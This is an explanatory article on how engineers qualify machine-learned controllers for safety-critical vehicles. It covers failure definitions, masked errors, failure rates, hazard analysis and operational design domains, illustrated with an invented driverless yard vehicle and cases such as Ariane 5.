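# Safety qualification of machine-learned controllers: what counts as a failure, and how to test for failures that depend on context

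## Learned controllers, qualification and the role of context

A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from a trained model, a mathematical function that a learning algorithm has fitted to data. Engineers are building such controllers into road vehicles, drones, aircraft systems and mobile robots, where a wrong command can injure people. Before a learned controller enters service, its developers must qualify it by showing, through agreed tests and analysis, that it meets its requirements for a stated use.

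Learned controllers are harder to qualify than ordinary software for two reasons. Developers can rarely write down the correct output for every input, so they have no complete standard to check the model against. The consequences of a wrong output also depend on conditions outside the model, such as speed, weather, traffic and the state of the machine, so the same mistake may cause an accident one day and not another.

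### Two designs and a feedback loop

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For example, a barometer senses air pressure, and the system works out its altitude from the reading, chooses a course and moves. The two main designs of learned controller differ in whether they use learning in the "understand" step or the "decide" step.

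In the more common arrangement, a trained perception model feeds a conventional control law, a rule written by engineers that turns the model's output into a command. Developers usually build the model by supervised learning, training it on many example inputs labelled with the right answers. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft example, an emergency braking system for taxiing. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and for each image a neural network outputs whether it has found a No Entry sign. Another program takes 12 of these outputs at a time and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive, in any order. A conventional braking controller alerts the crew or applies the brakes only after that confirmation, so the crew can still be warned if the network misses the sign in one image. The number 12 follows from how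 often the network produces an output, a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres, and has little to do with the network's accuracy.

The other design is a trained policy, which issues the commands itself. Developers often produce one by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself by trial and error to collect more. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the result as a control law that maps observed states to control actions. Such policies can handle complex machines very well, though the National Academies warn that they may become unstable and cause crashes. A policy also gives an assessor less to inspect than a perception model does. An assessor can check whether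 a sign was there and whether a perception model detected it, but a policy produces no such intermediate result, and it may take several seconds of motion to tell whether a steering or braking command was good.

Both designs operate in a feedback loop. The controller's action changes the machine's position, and sometimes its surroundings, and the sensors then measure the result. If a learned steering controller turns slightly too far left, the next camera image comes from a position slightly off the normal path. The training data may hold few examples from such positions, so the next steering error may be larger. Feedback can also correct an error. A vehicle that fails to detect a distant obstacle may still detect it in time as it gets closer, because the obstacle fills more of the image.

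Testers distinguish open-loop tests from closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the model's outputs with reference answers on recorded or fixed inputs. In a closed-loop test, the outputs act on a real or simulated system and so change the inputs that follow. A model can score well in an open-loop test and still behave badly in a closed-loop one.

### How engineers qualify conventional software

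Civil aviation has the most fully worked-out method for ordinary software, set out in the guidance document DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software complies with the airworthiness rules. Developers who take this route should satisfy every objective for the level of their software, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

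That level comes from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the ways each function could fail, grade the severity of the worst credible effect, and assign the software a development assurance level from A, the most critical, to E, which has no objectives. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 26 objectives at Level D, 63 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. The levels prescribe how rigorously people must work but set no failure probability for the software. Pai notes that the guidelines avoid the idea on purpose. Numerical targets apply to hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates engineers can estimate.

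Engineers then refine the requirements that the system design has allocated to software into high-level software requirements. They also design a software architecture, and at Level C and above they refine the high-level requirements into low-level ones before programmers write the code. At each step, reviewers check that the new layer complies with the one above it and record the links between them. These links provide traceability, which means that one can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a piece of code and find out why it exists. Testers run the finished program to confirm that it meets its requirements and handles abnormal inputs, and they check that it is compatible with the computer it will run on in flight. At the higher levels they also measure structural coverage, such as whether the tests have executed every statement. Holloway treats coverage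 as a ground for confidence rather than proof of correctness, since untested code may still be correct.

DO-178C gives little explanation of why following it should make an aircraft safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the missing reasoning and found an argument from correctness. According to this argument, the software is acceptably safe because it correctly implements its requirements, and because a separate safety process has already ensured that those requirements are valid and sufficient. Correctness is a different property from safety, and is evidence of it only if the requirements are good. Standards for industrial equipment and road vehicles differ in detail (many use "safety integrity levels" where aviation has assurance levels), but they also derive requirements from hazards and verify against those requirements.

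### Why the method fits learned controllers poorly

A top-level requirement for a learned controller is often easy to state but hard to refine. Suppose a vehicle shall stop before it reaches a person. Refining this gives the requirement that the perception model shall detect every person in the camera image. To refine it further, a programmer would need a definition of "person" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. The National Academies give a similar example with a car, and doubt that engineers know how to specify that a car is present in an image.

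Pai puts the point in mathematical terms. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, *f* the trained model and *g* the true function that gives the required output for each input. The model is correct if

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

The requirements for a conventional program describe *g*, but for a learned one *g* is usually unknown, and the developers have only a finite set of examples of it. These examples serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The National Academies explain that safety between the examples rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their two labels. Some learning methods do not behave this way.

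Traceability is also harder to establish. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) observe in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* that the training data now encode what the low-level requirements used to state, and that for functions such as perception, developers cannot readily trace a written requirement into a data set. Individual weights in a neural network do not have their own requirements either, so developers cannot trace backwards from the weights. Code review and coverage are also much less useful. A typical feedforward network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a test on one image may execute every statement in the program and still reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

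The way machine learning teams work also conflicts with aviation standards. They train a model, examine its errors, change the data and train again, while the standards call for a sequence of documented phases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies this conflict as a recurring obstacle. European space projects face a similar problem. ECSS, which writes common standards for European space agencies and industry, acknowledges in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) that the existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and not learning systems.

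Measured accuracy does not easily replace the missing specification, because the usual performance metrics do not readily relate to safety objectives, as Agogino and colleagues report. Most such metrics are averages over a test set, and an average gives the same weight to a pedestrian missed at 80 metres on an empty dry road and a pedestrian missed at 15 metres in the rain. The National Academies regard an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, as excellent, while critical subsystems have to achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, since one figure counts wrong labels per image and the other counts failures of a subsystem, and a great many wrong labels never lead to a failure. An assessor needs to find out how many do, which accuracy alone cannot show.

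The conventional method can still be used for some learned components. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites work that fitted several, including a classifier of runway signs, into the existing aviation process up to Level C. ECSS offers guidance for every category of space software except the most critical. Incomplete specifications also predate machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that safety requirements for physical systems are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and the unwritten expectations of experts. People fill such gaps as they go. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves York for London with only a rough idea of the journey and decides the details on the way. A learned controller takes over many of those decisions, and its developers have to show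 in advance that it will make them safely. Dedicated rules are still being written. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group writing a European aviation standard for machine learning, lists its text as a draft due at the end of December 2026.

### A yard vehicle, and some terms

In this invented example, a driverless vehicle travels through a goods yard at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its learned controller detects obstacles and brakes after a delay of 0.5 s. The brakes then slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² on dry ground and 2.5 m/s² on wet ground. If the controller detects an obstacle late, by the same amount on both surfaces, the late detection can be harmless on dry ground and dangerous on wet ground.

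This can happen without any change inside the controller. A model that no longer learns once it is in service is deterministic, as Pai points out, so an identical input always produces an identical output, whether right or wrong. It does not fail at random the way a worn bearing does. Its error rate depends on how often difficult inputs arrive, and the seriousness of an error depends on the rest of the situation, including things the input may not show.

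An *error* is a difference between the model's output and the correct output, such as the late detection. A *failure mode* is a way a component fails, such as giving no output or giving output that is wrong, frozen or late. Engineers disagree about whether an error that does not affect the function should count as a failure. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle moving towards a person with too little room to stop. The corresponding term in civil aviation is "failure condition", which Pai treats as a synonym for *hazard*.

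The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which a system is designed. If the yard's operator intends to run the vehicle in the rain, the ODD includes wet ground, and the developers must show that the vehicle is safe there too. The vehicle also needs a way to tell whether current conditions fall within the ODD, because defining the domain does not keep the vehicle inside it. The National Academies warn that if this check is itself a learned model, such as a camera system that checks for fog, it will make errors of its own.

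A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour, such as low sun that delays a detection or the wet ground in the yard example. The term is from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". Older functional safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a mistake in the code. ISO 21448 covers cases in which every part works as intended but the system can't handle the situation. Many accidents with learned controllers would fall into this category, since a model that misses an obstacle in low sun has usually not malfunctioned.

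An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Holloway and Graydon name claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions as its five components. For the yard vehicle, a claim might be that it stops before reaching any person in its path. Brake tests on both surfaces would be part of the evidence, the ODD would supply the context, and one assumption might be that the operator replaces worn tyres. Without the context, the claim has no definite meaning. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents in a retirement home and a physically identical one that works in a factory. The hazards and the measures against them differ between the two settings, so an assurance case written for one robot cannot simply be reused for the other.

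An assessor deciding whether the yard vehicle may enter service needs answers to the following questions. Their order matters because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Which events count as failures, and do errors without any effect on the function belong among them?
2. In which operating conditions will the vehicle work, and how late or how wrong can a detection be in each of them before the vehicle can no longer stop in time?
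3. What do regulators and standards accept, and how much of the permitted risk may the learned controller take up?
4. How does the controller behave when its own outputs determine its next inputs?
5. How often does it fail in each operating condition, and how certain is that figure?
6. Can a mathematical proof cover states that no test has reached?
7. What will detect a failing controller during operation, and what will take over from it?
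8. Do the argument and the evidence together support the claim that the vehicle is safe enough for this yard?
9. What do the data from service show, and which parts of the evidence must the developers renew after a change to the model, the vehicle or the yard?

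## Does an error count as a failure if the function is unaffected?

The yard vehicle needs 15 m to stop on dry ground and 25 m on wet ground, including the 5 m it covers during the half-second delay before braking. Suppose a person comes into view 30 m ahead and the perception model detects them one second late, when the vehicle is 20 m away. The vehicle stops with 5 m to spare on dry ground but hits the person at 5 m/s on wet ground.

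The collision is clearly a failure. Engineers disagree about whether the dry run is one, and two assessors who score it differently will report different failure rates for the same model on the same test runs.

### From fault to failure

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Many errors never lead to a failure, and a fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

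Whether an error becomes a failure depends partly on redundancy. Designers add some on purpose, but Avižienis and colleagues think it is hard to build a system without any, so unintentional redundancy often prevents failures too. The outcome also depends on how the system behaves, since the system may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. In the yard, a missed detection in one camera image disappears when the next image arrives, and the spare stopping distance on dry ground makes up for a late detection, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

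On this account, the perception model failed on dry ground if its job is to report people on time, but the vehicle did not. A component fails when an error reaches its own output, even if the error stays inside the larger system. That failure is a new fault in the larger system. So one event can be both a failure of the model and a harmless error in the vehicle. Much of the disagreement over masked errors (errors that did not affect the function in the conditions where they occurred) goes away once people write "failure of the model" or "failure of the vehicle" instead of just "failure".

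Other standards use the same terms in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the international vocabulary for software engineering, in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is that mistake as it appears in the software, so the error comes before the fault. A failure is the loss of the ability to perform a required function, or the inability to perform it within specified limits. Under that definition, a late detection is a failure only if someone has specified a time limit for detection.

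Often nobody has adequately specified the function of a learned component. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can also fail because the specification did not describe the function adequately. This is one of several causes of failure in ordinary software, but it will be a common one for a model whose specification consists largely of training examples.

### How other fields score harmless events

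IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, classifies hardware failures by their effect on the safety function. A dangerous failure stops the function from working when needed, or makes it less likely to work. A safe failure trips the system into a safe state, or makes a trip more likely. The 2010 revision added two categories. A "no-effect" failure occurs in an element that plays a part in the safety function, but the failure does not directly affect the function. A "no-part" failure occurs in a component that plays no part in the function.

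The chip maker Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* traces the no-effect class to abuse of a figure called the safe failure fraction. The higher the fraction, the more a designer may rely on an element without a backup:

safe failure fraction = (safe + detected dangerous failures) / (all safe + all dangerous failures)

Under the older definitions, a harmless failure could count as safe, so designers could raise the safe failure fraction by adding circuitry unrelated to safety. For example, a hypothetical element with 50 safe, 30 detected dangerous and 20 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours has a fraction of 80 percent. Adding 100 harmless failures and counting them as safe raises it to 90 percent, although the 20 undetected dangerous failures remain. For a complex element without redundancy, that change would raise the highest safety integrity level it can support from 1 to 2.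 No-effect failures are now excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. Analog Devices reports that some experts now disapprove of the old shortcut of assuming that half of all failures are safe and half dangerous, because it leaves no room for failures that are neither.

The revision left some cases hard to classify. In one of the blog's examples, a sensor with a rated accuracy of ±2% measures a toxic gas that can kill at concentrations above 10%. One bit in the sensor's electronics sticks at zero, and the reading comes out 1% too low. An engineer can call this failure dangerous, because the alarm is now less likely to sound in time, or no-effect, because the reading is still within the rated accuracy. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not have a no-effect class, and engineers who use it typically count harmless failures as safe. The same failure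 can therefore improve the score of a system in a car but be excluded from the score of a system in a factory.

Electromagnetic immunity tests grade equipment only on its performance while and after a laboratory exposes it to disturbances such as radio fields, electrostatic discharges or power-line surges. Under criterion A, the equipment keeps working within the manufacturer's specified limits. Criterion B allows a temporary degradation that ends by itself, and criterion C allows one that an operator has to clear. The basic test standards also have a grade for losses from which the equipment cannot recover. A memory bit flip that error correction repairs does not affect the grade. But the grade applies only to a stated level of disturbance, so passing at 3 volts per metre does not show that the equipment would pass at 10.

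Before a US Army reliability test begins, developers, users and testers agree on a document called the Failure Definition and Scoring Criteria, which lists the essential functions of, say, a truck and defines what counts as losing one. Test staff write up every incident, and a scoring conference then classifies each by whether it forced the crew to abandon the mission, caused the loss of an essential function without ending the mission, or did neither. The conference also decides whether to attribute a failure to the hardware, the software, the crew or something else. Harmless incidents do not count against the truck's reliability, but the reports stay on file.

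### Accuracy and safety need separate thresholds

Assessors using these scoring schemes mostly look for something that has gone wrong in a component, but a learned component can also create a hazard when its output is correct. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives the example of a lane-keeping system whose model finds lane markings and estimates the distance to them. Road workers have removed a marking but left visible traces, and the training data contained nothing like it. The model finds the old marking and measures the distance to it correctly, so the car steers by the wrong line and may enter the neighbouring lane.

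Smith and colleagues define a hazard contribution mode as a way the output of a learned component can help bring about a hazardous state of the system. The category overlaps with failure modes, but it excludes failure modes that never contribute to a hazard and includes some contributions that involve no failure. Smith and colleagues want engineers to use hazard contribution modes alongside failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences.

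Their scheme needs three limits: an accuracy bound, a requirement, and a safety threshold. The accuracy bound is how far an output may lie from a reference value, such as the true distance, and still count as accurate. The requirement is usually looser, so an output can be inaccurate and still acceptable in operation. An output that breaks the requirement has failed. Engineers derive the safety threshold separately, by starting from the states that the whole system must avoid and working back to what the component may do.

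The yard vehicle can illustrate all three. Suppose a detection counts as accurate if it is at most 0.2 s late, and the requirement allows a delay of up to 0.8 s. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels one metre during each tenth of a second of delay.

| Person comes into view at | Detection late by | Person detected at | Against accuracy bound and requirement | Result on dry ground | Result on wet ground |
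|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.1 s | 29 m | Accurate | Stops with 14 m to spare | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| 30 m | 0.3 s | 27 m | Inaccurate but acceptable | Stops with 12 m to spare | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 26 m | 0.2 s | 24 m | Accurate | Stops with 9 m to spare | Hits the person at 2.2 m/s |
| 30 m | 0.6 s | 24 m | Inaccurate but acceptable | Stops with 9 m to spare | Hits the person at 2.2 m/s |
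| 30 m | 1.0 s | 20 m | Failed | Stops with 5 m to spare | Hits the person at 5 m/s |

No single limit on lateness separates the harmful cases in these rows from the harmless ones. A limit of 0.2 s would reject the harmless delay of 0.3 s and accept the accurate detection that ended in a collision because the person stepped out closer to the vehicle. The requirement of 0.8 s might suit a dry yard but is useless in the rain. Even the output that failed its requirement did no harm on dry ground.

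Tightening the accuracy bound would not help with the removed lane marking either, because the distance was already correct. Smith and colleagues suggest including known precursors of hazards, such as altered markings, in the training and test data and penalising them in the training objective.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish performance that developers expect, having seen it in validation, from performance that surprises them. A collision-avoidance policy for a drone might learn to bank left because this earned the most reward in training. If another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so banking left could be catastrophic. Unexpected performance can also be a plain error, as a pedestrian model with good average scores may miss someone in dark clothes against a dark background. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent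 hazards from expected performance, but that hazards from unexpected performance require detection and recovery during operation.

The scheme is conceptual. Smith and colleagues set their safety threshold arbitrarily to illustrate the idea and left methods for setting one to others. They give an assessor good reason to ask for separate limits but don't propose values for them.

### The case for counting only lost functions

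A yard operator buys a braking system to stop a vehicle and can check whether it stopped. Intermediate errors are far more common and much less informative. A perception model that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If one percent are wrong, a tester who counts every error will report 360 failures an hour, even if the vehicle never hits anything.

Good designers expect such errors. The taxiing system that Pai described can miss a No Entry sign in one image and still warn the crew. Counting each miss as a failure would give its designers no credit for making the system tolerate misses.

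Counting every error as a failure could even make a design look worse when protection is added. Analog Devices describes a chip that fails dangerously if its ground pin loses contact. The designer adds a second ground pin, so the function is lost only if both pins lose contact. If each lost contact is still counted as a dangerous failure, the calculated dangerous failure rate doubles, even though the new chip is safer.

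Counting errors can also lead developers to make the wrong improvements. Detecting distant parked containers more reliably reduces the count but may not make the vehicle safer, while the accurate but hazardous outputs that Smith and colleagues describe are never counted. Errors are also harder to judge than outcomes. Testers can measure whether the vehicle stopped short of a test dummy, but whether the model should have recognised a half-hidden person at 30 m depends on a label, and two people labelling the image may disagree.

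These are strong reasons not to approve or reject a controller on its raw number of errors, but weaker reasons to ignore errors, because they all depend on the current conditions and design staying the same.

### The case for counting every error

The late detection was harmless only because the ground was dry. If the operational design domain includes rain, an assessor can learn little from a thousand collision-free dry runs about the wet runs, where someone is most likely to be hurt.

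Masked errors also reduce the safety margin. With a person in view at 30 m on dry ground, the vehicle needs 15 m to stop, so it has 15 m to spare. Detecting the person one second late uses up 10 m of that. Suppose an overloaded computer sometimes adds another 0.6 s, a delay that would also be harmless by itself. If both delays occur together, the vehicle has only 14 m in which to stop, and it hits the person. A tester who counted only lost functions as failures would have recorded neither delay when it occurred alone. An Analog Devices blog describes a similar case in hardware. When a diagnostic circuit breaks, the safety function still works, so the blog classes the breakage as no-effect. But the next failure in the main channel will go undetected, and the calculated probability of a dangerous failure goes up.

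Developers also reuse components, and whatever masked an error in the old system may be missing from the new one. The standard example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value well below that limit, and the programmers had left the conversion unprotected against overflow, partly to limit the computer's workload. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the value overflowed in the backup unit and, less than a tenth of a second later, in the active one.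 Both units shut down. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite the Ariane 5 accident as proof that even a small change in how software is used can have catastrophic effects. But the routine that overflowed aligned the inertial reference system before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. An analyst would probably have classed a wrong value in it as harmless. The value itself was harmless, but the inertial reference units responded to it by shutting down, which destroyed the rocket.

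A stricter count of errors on Ariane 4 would not have given any warning either. The overflow had never happened there, so the fault was dormant and there was no masked error to record. It might have helped to record how close the value had come to its limit, along with the assumption that the trajectory would keep it small.

### Scoring the failures and logging the rest

A workable compromise is to base acceptance on lost functions and have testers log each masked error along with the condition that masked it. An entry for the yard vehicle might read "person in view at 30 m, detected at 20 m, speed 10 m/s, dry ground, stopped with 5 m to spare". An engineer can then substitute the stopping distance for wet ground and see that the vehicle would have needed another 5 m to stop. If someone later fits the same model to a faster vehicle, engineers can use the old log to find which detections would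 come too late.

Statistical evaluation also depends on complete records. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) requires evaluators to observe and record every failure, including any that another failure has masked. Masking is a narrower problem than harmless errors in general, but an evaluator who discards harmless errors also loses the information needed to revise the estimate when conditions change.

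The compromise works well for the gas sensor. Testers can log a reading that is 1% too low without first deciding whether the error is dangerous or no-effect, and they will have the record if a second fault adds another 2%. It works less well for the removed lane marking, because the model's output was correct and the error log would be empty. Only a test that includes such markings and lets the car steer would reveal the problem. For a case like Ariane 5, testers would have to log margins as well as errors. In the yard, that means recording the spare stopping distance in every run, even when the model makes no errors.

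If the developers choose when to test, they can test on dry days, when late detections cause no loss of function, and leave the logged detections unreviewed. Two rules would close this loophole. First, the parties should fix the mix of test conditions in advance, as the US Army does with its scoring criteria. Second, if a recalculation shows that a logged error would have caused the function to fail in some condition within the operational design domain, the developers should have to test in that condition before approval.

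To log errors, engineers need a reference to compare the model's outputs with. On a test track, they know where they put the dummy and when it came into view. In service, nobody knows what the model overlooked unless something like a near miss reveals it, so the log will have gaps once the vehicle starts to encounter real people. Errors that a runtime monitor catches are easier to find and should also be logged, with the monitor recorded as the masking condition.

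### Do trained models have failure modes and failure rates?

Some engineers doubt that counting a model's errors can yield a failure rate, however those errors are scored. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, raised this question on a mailing list for system safety engineers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted failure modes and failure rates as valid concepts for trained models in its draft guidance. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither. The committees writing the aviation standard for machine learning were already divided over the question, as engineers have long been divided over whether the concepts apply to conventional software.

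The easier part of the dispute is whether machine-learned models can have failure modes. Avižienis and colleagues define failure modes by what the user of a service receives, such as wrong content, bad timing or no output, without assuming that failures come from wear or chance. A perception model can clearly fail in these ways, for example by producing late or frozen output. The ECSS handbook includes a taxonomy of failure modes for machine learning and an example FMEA table.

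People use the term "failure mode" to mean different things. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Pai (2019) noticed that one published list mixed the failure modes of learned components with those of the process that produces them, which are better understood as potential causes. In *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), the self-driving truck company Torc deliberately focuses on the process, assigning failure modes and remedies to each stage of a typical machine learning pipeline.

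Khlaaf rejects FMEA as a way of assessing AI because engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random. AI systems fail systematically, because of their design, and often through interactions that no list of component defects will contain. That is a good reason not to rely on FMEA alone, but engineers can still list "late output" in an FMEA table and work out what the vehicle would do.

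The argument over failure rates is older. Daniels and Tudor reject them for software, as DO-178C does, and show how a record without failures can mislead. A program with a 16-bit counter may run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that cannot handle leap days could have started on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and crashed on 29 February 2020.

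Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that neither example meets the conditions for the statistics. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same probability of success, like tosses of one coin. To treat a program this way, an evaluator has to define what a trial is, start each one from the same internal state, and draw the inputs from a fixed operational profile. The counter does not meet the condition on the starting state. In the leap-year case, the date is itself an input, and no trial had included that date. Ladkin's example of a system that does qualify is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and resets completely after each use. British regulators require a statistical evaluation of such systems.

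So a deterministic program can have a failure probability, because chance enters through the inputs. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x*, and *F* is the set of inputs on which the program fails, then

P(failure) = sum of *p*(*x*) over all *x* in *F*.

For a learned controller, *x* has to describe the whole situation, including things the model cannot see, such as the grip of the tyres. Suppose the yard vehicle's model detects a person one second late in 8 of every 1,000 encounters, whatever the surface, and detects the rest promptly. People always come into view at 30 m, and one encounter in five takes place on wet ground. Late detections are harmless in the dry but cause a collision in the wet, so the vehicle fails in 1.6 of every 1,000 encounters. With the same model, the rate would be zero in a yard that is always dry and 8 per 1,000 in one that is always wet. In *Software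 reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 discussion on the same mailing list, one contributor made the general point that if a program succeeds on at least one input and fails on at least one other, its reliability can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the choice of inputs.

The rate is meaningful only if future inputs have the same distribution as those in the record, a condition Ladkin insists on in a 2015 paper. The paper describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. The developer had not known about an input that mattered, and any statistics that left it out would have been unreliable.

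It is less clear that models should be treated differently from other software. In *Failure Modes in ML*, Jones (2019) regards them as essentially programs, while Hunter (2019) thinks it is too early to dismiss their failures as ordinary software failures. Hunter distinguishes a model that developers lock after validation from one that keeps learning and acquiring new faults. For a locked model, Jones seems to be right, at least logically, because a distribution of inputs gives a hand-written braking program a failure rate just as it gives one to a model.

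Current practice mostly avoids estimating a failure rate for software. In a 2024 exchange on the list, one engineer reported that FAA guidance assigns software a failure rate of zero in fault trees, which are diagrams of how causes combine to produce an accident, because nobody can estimate the real rate reliably. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, answered that the regulation itself makes no exception for software. According to IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but they may claim the target failure figure for a safety function once they meet all the standard's requirements. This approach suits trained models poorly because, as Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*,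 the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and statistical evaluation, the theoretical alternative, remains controversial for safety-related software.

EASA's position is therefore inconsistent in principle, but a practical difference between conventional programs and perception models makes it easier to defend. When developers find an input on which a conventional program fails, they normally correct the program, so the remaining failures are ones they have never seen and can hardly estimate. A perception model usually enters service with known errors that its developers cannot remove. Those errors are often frequent enough to measure, provided that developers also measure the conditions in which each error would stop the vehicle from performing its function.

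## Describing operating conditions and deriving failure thresholds

Engineers find those conditions by working from the whole vehicle down to its controller. They list the vehicle's hazards and the ways the controller's output can fail, and look for the operating conditions in which each failure would create a hazard. Then they calculate a failure threshold for each condition, meaning the size or duration of error beyond which the vehicle cannot do its job safely.

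### Hazards and failure modes

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this procedure to a simulated delivery drone that a trained policy flies through a forest. It starts from engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. The analyst lists losses, such as an injury or a wrecked drone, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, so neither strong wind nor a broken sensor qualifies. One of the drone's hazards is flying closer than 0.25 m to an obstacle. The yard vehicle has two main hazards: moving towards a person with too little room to stop, and braking hard with another vehicle too close behind.

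STPA then examines whether each control action can create a hazard if the controller omits it, performs it when it isn't needed, performs it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. A trained policy has no separate obstacle-avoidance part to inspect, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the flight into phases and tested each one. With a single tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs, although it broke the separation limit. In a 9 m/s wind, it succeeded in 55 percent of runs and failed mainly because it steered away too weakly or too strongly.

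The same questions yield a list of failure modes for the yard vehicle, which again travels at 10 m/s. All figures are illustrative.

| Controller's output | Effect on the vehicle | What makes it hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps its last command or brakes, depending on the design | A person ahead if it keeps going, a close follower if it brakes |
| Wrong: misses a person | Does not brake | Any person in its path |
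| Wrong: reports an obstacle that is not there | Brakes for nothing | A close follower |
| Frozen at "path clear" for 1 s | Travels up to 10 m before it can react to a new obstacle | A person who comes into view closer than 25 m on dry ground or 35 m on wet ground |
| Late by 1 s | Travels an extra 10 m before braking | The same distances |
| Oscillating between "person" and "path clear" | Brakes half the time, which halves the average deceleration | A person who comes into view closer than 25 m on dry ground or 45 m on wet ground |

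To this list engineers should add the accurate but hazardous outputs that Smith and colleagues describe, such as correctly locating a removed lane marking.

How serious a failure mode is depends on the situation. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each combination of malfunction and situation for severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such assessments from industrial projects, all for the same malfunction, in which a car's drive system produces force that nobody requested. Only the situation varied, through conditions such as road, weather,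 visibility, traffic and speed, and the results ranged from QM to ASIL C.

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models often left out the part of the situation that made the malfunction dangerous. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for assigning the ASIL, on a measure that weights every level equally. When the models had to write out their reasoning, the share of ASIL A to C cases that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. Human experts also find the task hard, but two engineers who reviewed each case independently agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations.

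### Writing conditions as parameters and ranges

An operational design domain (ODD) usually takes the form of a list of parameters with permitted ranges, plus rules that link them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the list the taxonomy and the rules the ontology. For a car, the taxonomy might include speed and the ontology might include the way the tightest possible turn depends on speed. An ODD for the yard vehicle could begin like this:

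| Parameter | Permitted range | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Ground | Level, dry or wet, free of ice | Site map, rain sensor, thermometer |
| Light | Daylight or working floodlights | Light sensor |
| Brakes | Able to reach at least 4 m/s² on dry ground | Brake test at the start of each shift |
| Tyres | At least 2 mm of tread | Workshop inspection |

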